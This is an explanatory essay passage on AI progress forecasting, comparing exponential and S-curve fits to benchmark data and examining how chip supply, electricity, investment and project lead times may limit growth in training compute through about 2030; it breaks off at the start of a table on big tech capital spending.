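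Ge and colleagues' paper also appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) under a new title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they still place the inflection point in the past, but give neither a date nor revised figures. They still aim to expose how fragile exponential forecasts are, and now also call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview support that call, since they count against the S-curve forecast as well.

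### Tests on later data

A curve with more parameters can usually fit the data more closely, even if it predicts badly. A better test is to fit a curve to older models' results and see how well it predicts those of newer ones. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which requires models to write working code under tight restrictions.

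Epoch compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models
- a straight line with at most one bend
- a line with a slowly growing slope (log-augmented)
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so the straight line means that the horizon in minutes grows exponentially. The curve listed as exponential would mean that the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

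Epoch tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured how far the predictions were from later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided in advance that its main criterion would be the average error over the following six months. The broad conclusions were the same under all four ways it tried of preparing the data, such as using only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases of three large developers.

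Progress since 2023 on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best across these three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

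On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, so it may not extend to other abilities.

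Epoch's result is good evidence against the view that progress was already slowing by early 2026. It is less useful for deciding whether an S-curve will flatten later, because none of the eight candidates has a ceiling and five of them can only get steeper. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight, since someone forecasting in early 2024 wouldn't have known to group reasoning models separately.

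A forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), did include a curve with a ceiling. It used METR's results on individual tasks and allowed for some tasks being harder for AI than others of the same length. It then compared four trends in ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well on a score that estimates how well a model would predict omitted data. Their forecasts for when AI systems will have a 50% chance of completing one-month tasks were very different:

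| Trend in ability | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levelling off | almost never | |

Each interval is calculated as if its own trend were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which trend to use. One METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The author added the older models, and the four trends still fitted almost equally well. In a reply to the post, Korenblit reported fitting a line with a bend, which the post had left out. The bend fell in early 2024 and ability grew almost eight times as fast after it, but the bent line fitted only slightly better than a single line.

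Epoch's evidence for acceleration in METR's data looks stronger than this, partly because Epoch treated every published horizon as exact. The forum post's analysis started from the task results, so it accounted for more of the uncertainty, though it still treated the human completion times as known. The combined evidence favours a faster pace since 2024, but the time-horizon data can't show how long that pace will last.

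### How long an unexplained trend lasts

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the S-curve argument. He agrees that every exponential trend must end, but points out that this is no reason to expect it to end soon. His leading example is a curve from Ge and colleagues, which the next AI model exceeded. He also cites United Nations projections that repeatedly and wrongly showed falling birth rates leveling off, and energy forecasts with the same error about the growth of solar power.

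These cases show that people often expect a plateau too early, but not how often, because Alexander chose cases where the forecast had failed. He also describes a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which reached its limits, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. An epidemic, for example, slows when it runs out of people to infect. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law, by which it should last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that we probably aren't seeing the trend at a special moment. If we are equally likely to be at any point in its life, and it has lasted T years, then:

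P(it ends within the next y years) = y / (T + y)

Alexander explains the idea with geysers. If all you know about a geyser is that it last erupted 10 minutes ago, the formula gives a 60/70, or 86%, chance of an eruption within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is almost zero. For AI, he counts seven years from 2019, often taken as the start of the scaling era. This gives the trend a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more.

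The answer depends heavily on the start date. Alexander also says that AI has been improving dramatically since 2017, and the rule as he states it counts from the last time the trend changed. Epoch, METR and Korenblit all find a change in 2024. Counting whole years up to 2026, the results are:

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | 18% |
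| 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% |

The last two rows are consistent because they describe different trends. The trend that began in 2019 is rapid growth at any pace, and the one that began in 2024 is growth at the recent, faster pace. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the faster pace would end, but growth would still be far from a plateau. The faster pace could also end because growth speeds up again. Someone who applied the rule at the start of 2024 to the five years since 2019 would have put the chance of a change within a year at 1/6, and the change that came was an acceleration. The 22% is therefore not a forecast of stagnation.

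The assumption that we are at a random point is also doubtful. People tend to wait until a trend has become impressive, or until they see signs of trouble, before asking how long it will last. If they usually start asking late in a boom, the trend has less time left than the rule implies.

The rule also works badly for long periods because it doesn't account for how large an exponentially growing quantity becomes. It gives a 7% chance that a seven-year-old trend will last another 93 years. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that would mean about 159 more doublings, multiplying it by more than 10 to the power of 47. The rule gives even odds that the trend will last another seven years, which would mean 12 more doublings. A horizon of 16 hours would then grow to about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

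Knowledge of the inputs can justify a shorter or longer forecast than the rule gives. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it would reach about 610 times its present level after seven more years, so growth this fast is very unlikely to last that long. An abrupt end in the next year or two may be less likely than the rule suggests, because companies plan and pay for data centres well in advance. Alexander reports that forecasters who model the inputs expect the current rate of scaling to be possible for a few more years. After that, their forecasts depend partly on whether AI speeds up its own development.

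Alexander argues that people who claim AI will never reach some worrying level must either present a model of the inputs or explain why they reject Lindy's law. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who expects the present growth to last another decade.

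## How one method levels off while the frontier keeps rising

Progress from one method of building AI can follow an S-curve while the frontier keeps rising. A newer method may still be improving when the older one stops producing gains, and developers can combine the two.

### Staggered S-curves

Suppose that three training methods each multiply a model's time horizon by a factor that starts near 1 (no effect) and levels off at 10. In year t, the factor is 1 + 9 / (1 + 4^(m − t)), where m is the year of the method's inflection point. The inflection points come in years 2, 5 and 8, and the horizon without any of the methods is one minute.

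| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Horizon | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.8 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 3 min | |
| 2 | × 5.5 | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | 6 min | 2.2-fold |
| 3 | × 8.2 | × 1.5 | × 1.0 | 13 min | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | × 9.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.0 | 27 min | 2.2-fold |
| 5 | × 9.9 | × 5.5 | × 1.1 | 62 min | 2.2-fold |
| 6 | × 10.0 | × 8.2 | × 1.5 | 125 min | 2.0-fold |
| 7 | × 10.0 | × 9.5 | × 2.8 | 265 min | 2.1-fold |
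| 8 | × 10.0 | × 9.9 | × 5.5 | 542 min | 2.0-fold |
| 9 | × 10.0 | × 10.0 | × 8.2 | 817 min | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | × 10.0 | × 10.0 | × 9.5 | 946 min | 1.2-fold |
| 11 | × 10.0 | × 10.0 | × 9.9 | 986 min | 1.0-fold |

The horizon roughly doubles every year until year 8, although each method levels off. Someone who worked only on method A would correctly report in year 5 that it had almost stopped producing gains. After year 8 no new method takes over from method C, and within three years annual growth falls from roughly 100% to about 4%.

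A fourth method with its inflection point in year 11 would have kept the doublings going. If the inflection point had come in year 14 instead, growth would have dropped below 20% for two years and then recovered.

Ge and colleagues prove a more general result. Ge and colleagues multiply k identical S-curves, each with a ceiling of 1, and space their inflection points evenly:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

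Here x is time and α, the gap between inflection points, is at least 2. Long before its inflection point, each curve grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, so the product of k curves grows by e^k. Each curve that levels off removes one factor of e. With three curves, the product grows about 20-fold per unit of time at first, then very roughly 7-fold and then 2.7-fold. By the last inflection point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple after that.

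In the theorem, percentage growth therefore slows well before the plateau. It stays steady in the table because each method has almost no effect at first and then adds growth of its own. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data treats reasoning the way the table treats each method.

The final plateau follows from the assumptions that the number of curves is fixed and that each has a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave specialists to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. They also say one could divide AI progress more finely, into data preparation, training algorithms, network design and so on. If progress comes from dozens of small S-curves instead of two large ones, it matters much less when any one of them levels off.

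### The 2024 dispute over pretraining

Until 2024, developers made models more capable mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. In November of that year, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. He had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. At a conference in December he predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end, because computers keep improving but there is only one internet to take text from. He didn't expect AI progress to end with it, and said researchers were looking for the next thing to scale.

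Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed about scaling, which he expected to continue. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that November, he granted that data could run short, or that models could stop improving for reasons nobody understood. But he said he had seen people predict such limits many times, and that developers had found a way past them each time.

Even the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prominent critics of exaggerated claims about AI, disagreed with Sutskever, writing in December that it was too early to declare model scaling dead. They pointed out that people in the industry had changed their story very quickly and had a poor record of predicting AI progress.

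The method that took over was already public when the reports appeared. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In December it announced o3, which scored 76% on ARC-AGI within the test's cost limit and 88% with far more computation. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. These numbers exaggerate the improvement, because ARC-AGI scores climb steeply and OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the test's public practice problems. But growth on the ECI also sped up around then.

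Other developers caught up quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model and a description of its RL training, and in February, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can also reason at length.

Sutskever was therefore right that developers needed something new to scale, and Amodei was right that the frontier would keep rising. The reports about pretraining did not mean that AI progress as a whole was about to stop.

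### Had pretraining stopped or only paused?

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model at the time and did better than GPT-4o on most tests, but worse than the smaller reasoning models on difficult mathematics. Its input tokens cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer platform that July. So larger pretraining runs still brought gains, but for most uses they weren't worth the price.

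Companies already had a commercial reason to make models smaller, because many possible applications were held up by cost rather than by what models could do. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, cost about a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as capable. Ge and colleagues also attribute the levelling off of base ability to scaling being prohibitively expensive.

Pretraining seems to have improved since. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited much of the gain to better pretraining and rejected the idea that scaling was over. But he was promoting his company's product, and Google gave no figures that would let outsiders check his claim. OpenAI's perplexity scores are more direct evidence because they reflect pretraining alone. They dropped sharply in 2026 after their long flat stretch.

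This looks more like a pause than a permanent end. If pretraining had been close to a fixed ceiling in 2024, it shouldn't have produced a large drop two years later. The main doubt is that the flat stretch may come partly from OpenAI's change of tokenizer. If so, pretraining was improving all along, and the pause was smaller than it looks.

It is harder to say what ended the pause. Larger computers are an obvious candidate, since companies had spent those years building them, but cleaner data or better training methods would also lower perplexity. The cause matters for forecasts because, if larger computers were enough, pretraining should keep improving as long as companies can afford to build them, whereas gains from better methods depend on further discoveries.

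A method's ceiling can move. In 2024, pretraining ran into limits set by the computers, data and techniques of the time, and developers returned to it once those had changed. The model of staggered S-curves leaves this out because it gives every method a fixed ceiling.

### The AI100 panel on the limits of scaling

In November 2026 a panel of 12 experts, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, concluded that scaling is running into limits again. Their report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, is the third assessment of the field from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which is based at Stanford University and publishes one every five years.

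The panel credits scaling, the use of ever more compute and data, with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years. It finds that constraints on both are now shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that these constraints arise because developers have too little good new data left and the computing power that frontier models need has become too expensive. The panel expects further gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

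This claim is about one method, and the panel doesn't forecast stagnation. Smith reports that the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says the next five should be just as surprising if that pace is sustained. The shift the panel describes began two years earlier, with o1.

The panel's argument about data fits Sutskever's, but OpenAI's perplexity scores from 2026 count against the view that pretraining can bring little further improvement. The panel's argument about cost may prove more important. Constantin reports that the panel finds that investment in data centres and chips is larger than in earlier booms, but sees no sign of the benefits in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. If investors lose patience, they could stop paying for larger models while those models are still getting better. Giving models more time to reason wouldn't fully avoid the problem,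 since that uses compute too.

### Technologies that stopped improving

Progress in other technologies has often stopped and later resumed. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 long data series, from the efficiency of tractors to the length of bridges. It counts 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years.

Two of the 18 plateaus were only slowdowns, because the energy of particle accelerators never stopped rising. Of the other 16, three were still going on when the data ended. Progress resumed after the remaining 13, but seven of them had lasted 17 years or more. A successor method that took 17 years to arrive would come far too late to keep AI progress going through 2030.

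These numbers show that a technology can plateau even after rapid progress. Lasers raised the record for light intensity about ten-billion-fold in 16 years, and then the record didn't rise for 19 years. The numbers don't show how often technologies plateau in general, because AI Impacts chose the series as examples of progress stopping and identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis.

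AI Impacts suggests several possible causes, including physical limits, designs that have reached their best version, changes in cost, regulation and wars that redirect research. It mostly doesn't match them to particular series. The histories of five records, four of them from its collection, point to different obstacles:

| Record | Plateau | Main obstacle | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1939–1963 | Limits of cars driven through their wheels; war | Jet engines |
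| Light intensity | 1976–1995 | Intense pulses damaged the laser's own amplifier | Stretching each pulse before amplifying it |
| Superconducting temperature | 1988–2015 | Nobody knew of a better material | Hydrogen compounds under enormous pressure |
| Crewed altitude | 1970 to at least 2023 | No funded reason to go beyond the Moon | |
| Airspeed | 1976 onwards | Too little demand for faster jets | |

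The speed of piston-engined planes levelled off long before the overall air speed record did. A German piston-engined plane set a record of 755 km/h in 1939, and eighty years later the fastest ones were only about 100 km/h faster. Jets took over the overall record in the 1940s, and in July 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane raised it to 3,530 km/h, where it still stands.

The airspeed record stopped there even though faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane dropped from a bomber, had already flown at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, though it doesn't count for this record. But satellites could take over much of the work of spy planes, and airlines cared more about fuel than speed. American regulators' 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land can't explain why military planes stopped getting faster.

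Progress on superconductors, by contrast, stalled despite a strong motive, since a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature would be extremely valuable. Physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986 and quickly raised the record temperature, but then made little headway for decades. The material that finally broke the record in 2015 needs about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure, so it isn't of much practical use.

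Laser researchers had a reason to look for a new method and eventually found one. Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou published the pulse-stretching technique in 1985, nine years into the plateau, but the record did not rise for about another ten years. Chip manufacturers took less time to switch methods. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor performs per second, stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers then put several processors on each chip, and total computing power kept growing.

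The situation of AI in 2024 was most like that of processors. Pretraining had become too expensive for what it added, but customers still wanted better models and a successor method was already working. A future plateau could resemble that of the airspeed record if better models stop being worth their cost, or that of superconductors if companies are willing to pay for better models but nobody finds the next method.

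### Will the next method arrive in time?

People who expect progress to continue can point out that new methods have so far arrived when they were needed. Developers first scaled up pretraining, then used human feedback to train models to follow instructions, and then used RL to train them to reason. Far more people, with far more money, are now looking for the next method than were looking for the last one.

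New methods also tend to appear in research before they become dominant. Researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, more than two and a half years before OpenAI released a model trained to do so. The successor to today's reasoning training may therefore already exist as a modest result in a published paper.

The opposing argument is that each of these methods was a discovery, and nothing guaranteed that someone would make it in time. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's exponential forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They find this prediction understandable, since breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but see no guarantee that the pattern will continue. AI has had long gaps before. Expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, succeeded commercially until their market collapsed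 in the late 1980s, and neural networks didn't take over until about 2012. The field had much less money and computing power then, so a gap that long is less likely today.

The recent record is too short to show how reliably handovers come in time. The three methods above involve only two handovers. If each had a 70% chance of coming in time, both would have succeeded about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). If the chance was 95%, both would have succeeded 90% of the time. Two successes therefore favour the higher figure by less than two to one. But the chance that the next three handovers all come in time is 34% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher one.

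## Chips, electricity and money: how long computing power can keep growing

Pretraining, RL and long reasoning all run on the same kinds of chips, so a shortage of computing power would slow every method developers use today. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly 25 times as many as GPT-4's training did.

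Growth this fast will run into limits, which can delay it, slow it or stop it. A delay moves the same growth to a later date, a lower growth rate makes every further increase take longer, and a ceiling rules out further increases.

### What the fivefold growth consists of

The computation in a training run is the product of three factors:

computation = spending on hardware × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

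Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises about 3.5-fold a year. Over the long run, the performance that a dollar buys has improved about 1.4-fold a year, and 3.5 × 1.4 is 4.9, close to the observed growth. The 3.5 covers both larger systems and longer runs, since a company that keeps the same machines busy for twice as long pays about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs are getting longer by about 1.4-fold a year, which leaves 2.5 for hardware spending:

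2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 4.9

This split is approximate. Epoch AI elsewhere credits longer runs with about a third of the growth since 2018, compared with about a fifth here. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew only 1.9-fold a year. But on any of these estimates, better value for money supplies a small part of the growth, and companies have to pay for most of the rest. If some of the factors stop growing or slow down, the total changes like this:

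| Hardware spending | Performance per dollar | Run length | Total per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 | 1.4 years |
| × 2.5 | × 1.4 | no growth | × 3.5 | 1.8 years |
| × 1.5 | × 1.4 | no growth | × 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| no growth | × 1.4 | no growth | × 1.4 | 6.8 years |

Run length is the only one of the three with an obvious ceiling. A company that trained one model for two years would finish with a two-year-old design, and a competitor that started later with better chips and methods could overtake it. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach one year around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Growth in training compute would then drop from about fivefold to 3.5-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

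### When spending stops growing

Hardware spending matters far more. In a 2025 forum post, Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* works out what would happen if it stopped growing. Vladimir Nesov starts from three generations of training systems:

| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7 × 10^18 | |
| 2024 | about 100,000 Nvidia H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
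| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwells | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |

The speed of these training systems rose about 3.55-fold a year, and their cost rose 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. If the cost kept rising at that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov finds the first figure just about plausible, but thinks the cost probably can't reach the second unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

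Once funding stops growing, computing power grows only through the 1.4-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar. By Nesov's figures, training systems become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov's projection for 2026 has held up. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips in November 2026, somewhat more than the 1.1 million that his figures imply.

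Readers of the post mostly disputed the rate after 2028. Nvidia makes a very large profit on each chip, so prices could fall a long way if demand weakened. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut in the cost of a system would shorten the roughly 22 years by only 2.8, because it could happen only once. Another reader estimated future growth from the supply side, assuming that chip output grows 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold a year. Computing power would then grow 1.56-fold a year, so a 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years, still far slower than the recent pace.

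Growth would also slow more gradually for a company's total computing power than for its newest system. Suppose a company's spending on chips has grown 1.7-fold a year, each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, and old chips stay in use. Its total computing power then grows about 2.4-fold a year. If spending then stays flat, the total grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, because each year's purchases still add a lot to what the company already owns.

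A later forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, gives somewhat later dates. It forecasts that training systems will draw 2 gigawatts (GW) of power in 2028, rather than the 5 GW implied by the earlier trend, and will reach 5 GW between 2029 and 2031. After that, growth would fall to about the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. This limit therefore implies much slower growth starting sometime between 2028 and 2031, unless AI has earned enough by then to pay for more.

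### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as frontier training computation. Epoch AI reports that the rate was about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

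Frontier developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows, partly because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. Much of the rest went to running other companies' models or recommending videos and advertisements.

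In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Other frontier developers want chips too, so in practice the two companies' growth would have to slow sooner.

The leading AI developers can increase their share of the world's chips only up to a limit, which they could get close to around 2029 or 2030. Their computing power could then grow only about as fast as the world's supply, which is still doubling or tripling every year at present. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would require worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, compared with a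 world economy of somewhat more than $100 trillion today.

### Chips and memory

AI chips go through several industries before they reach a data centre. A fabrication plant, or fab, etches the processor's circuits onto a silicon wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading processors. A packaging plant then mounts the processor next to stacks of very fast memory on a base called a substrate. A shortage at any of these steps delays the finished chip.

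The supply of AI chips is growing fast but still falls short of demand. NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion worth of data-centre products in the quarter to late October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion*, the company still couldn't meet demand. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, are another large source of computing power. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million NVIDIA H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

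Memory seems to be the component in shortest supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion within six months. Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia also announced new suppliers for packaging and substrates and may pay some suppliers in advance so they can expand. In August, Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) described chip and memory supply as the emerging physical limits on SpaceX's plans.

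A shortage can also slow growth by raising prices. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders, and it expects this to lower its gross margin from 74.8% to about 71–72%. It plans new prices for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. Performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year on average since 2023. At that rate, a 10% price increase would cut a year's gain to 1.35-fold. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

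Fab capacity would take longer to limit growth. One reader of Nesov's post estimated in 2025 that AI chips took up only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production, which left chip designers plenty of room to expand without new fabs. If AI chip production grew 65% a year, as the same reader assumed, and TSMC added no capacity, AI would use all of that production after about four and a half to six years, or between 2029 and 2031. Another reader expected fab capacity to become a problem around 2028. After that, growth would depend mostly on how quickly companies can build new fabs, each of which takes four to five years.

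Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of about 75% for the year to January 2028. With performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold, the computing power it sells would grow 2.6-fold, slightly above the current industry trend. Nvidia has an interest in sounding optimistic, but its purchase commitments give it a strong reason to forecast honestly. Memory and packaging are therefore more likely to cause delays and higher prices through 2027 than to stop growth. Limits on fab capacity imply slower growth starting between 2028 and 2031.

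Counting operations also understates the improvement. An AI agent on a long task often has to wait for data from memory, so faster memory and better links between chips can matter more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Companies then have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

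### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had an electrical capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. Power use grows more slowly than computation because each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity. As OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled each year, its computing power grew about fourfold.

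In a study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI forecast that each of the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4–16 GW. The difficulty is getting that much power to the right place in time. A developer can connect a data centre to the grid, which may require new lines and power stations, or generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines.

According to TechRadar's Swedish report *SpaceX säger sig kunna bygga mer datorkapacitet än Google*, generating capacity at the Colossus 2 site should rise from 0.4 GW in January 2026 to about 2.4 GW in December. The site has 1,377 large batteries and 89 gas turbines, which together can produce about 2.5 GW. But environmental rules will eventually limit the turbines to about 1.24 GW. Mississippi regulators have allowed extra turbines only on condition that SpaceX phases them out by July 2027. SpaceX also expects about 1.2 GW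 from the grid, and analysts think it will need another 0.3 GW.

On-site generation gained SpaceX time, but the site will still need the grid. People who live nearby have also complained about it, as Bulgaria's БНТ Новини reports in *Спейсекс" може да задмине "Гугъл" по мощности за AI за 18 месеца* (2026). The same article says that by October, Elon Musk considered power generation, cooling and related equipment a tighter limit on SpaceX than chips. Two months earlier, the concern had been chips and memory.

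Musk wants to add 10 GW during 2027, which would bring SpaceX to about 13 GW. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis thinks this is feasible and has found about 9 GW of potential capacity at the sites it examined. But a finished building still needs power, cooling and servers before it can operate as a data centre, so 10 GW is better taken as an upper limit for that year.

Electricity has so far caused delays for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Local shortages will probably continue to delay individual projects by months or years. The forecast of 4–16 GW would require sites several times as large before 2030, and growth will slow more generally if permits, grid connections and turbine deliveries can't keep up. Electricity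 sets no ceiling in this period, since developers can build more power stations and spread training over several sites.

### Longer lead times

Even if companies can overcome every physical obstacle, larger projects take longer. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that this alone will slow the growth of computation. A lead time is the interval between planning a new model and releasing it. It gets longer as developers have to build more of the supply chain themselves:

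| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

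Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the length of a project. Epoch AI argues that investors won't commit a thousand times as much money at once. They prefer to pay for a moderate increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one, so the longer each project takes, the longer they wait to find out.

Epoch AI applied the argument to OpenAI, which it estimated in 2025 to have about $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI's estimate moves to around 2035, because the delays accumulate from one step to the next. Growth would then average about 1.5-fold a year.

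Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. Some projects go much faster than usual, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which was built in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have all the money, and better forecasts of what a model will earn would let investors decide before its release. The effect might also be half as large as estimated. Developers can also keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their existing computing power for training.

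So far investors have been less cautious than the argument assumes. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold rate that was expected to slow. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases. Companies with such commitments now pay for the next step before they see the results of the last one.

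The construction times are real, however. Microsoft reduced its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity it had ordered. Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeds supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Lead times would lower the growth rate gradually, and they will matter most toward 2030, when the industry has to wait for new fabs.

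### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this construction. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is their spending on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. It was $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Fitzgerald includes more of Amazon's leased equipment and gets a little over $210 billion. The next table shows the quarterly figures and the companies' forecasts for the year, as Fitzgerald lists them. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its business after capex.

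| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Expected capex, 2026 |
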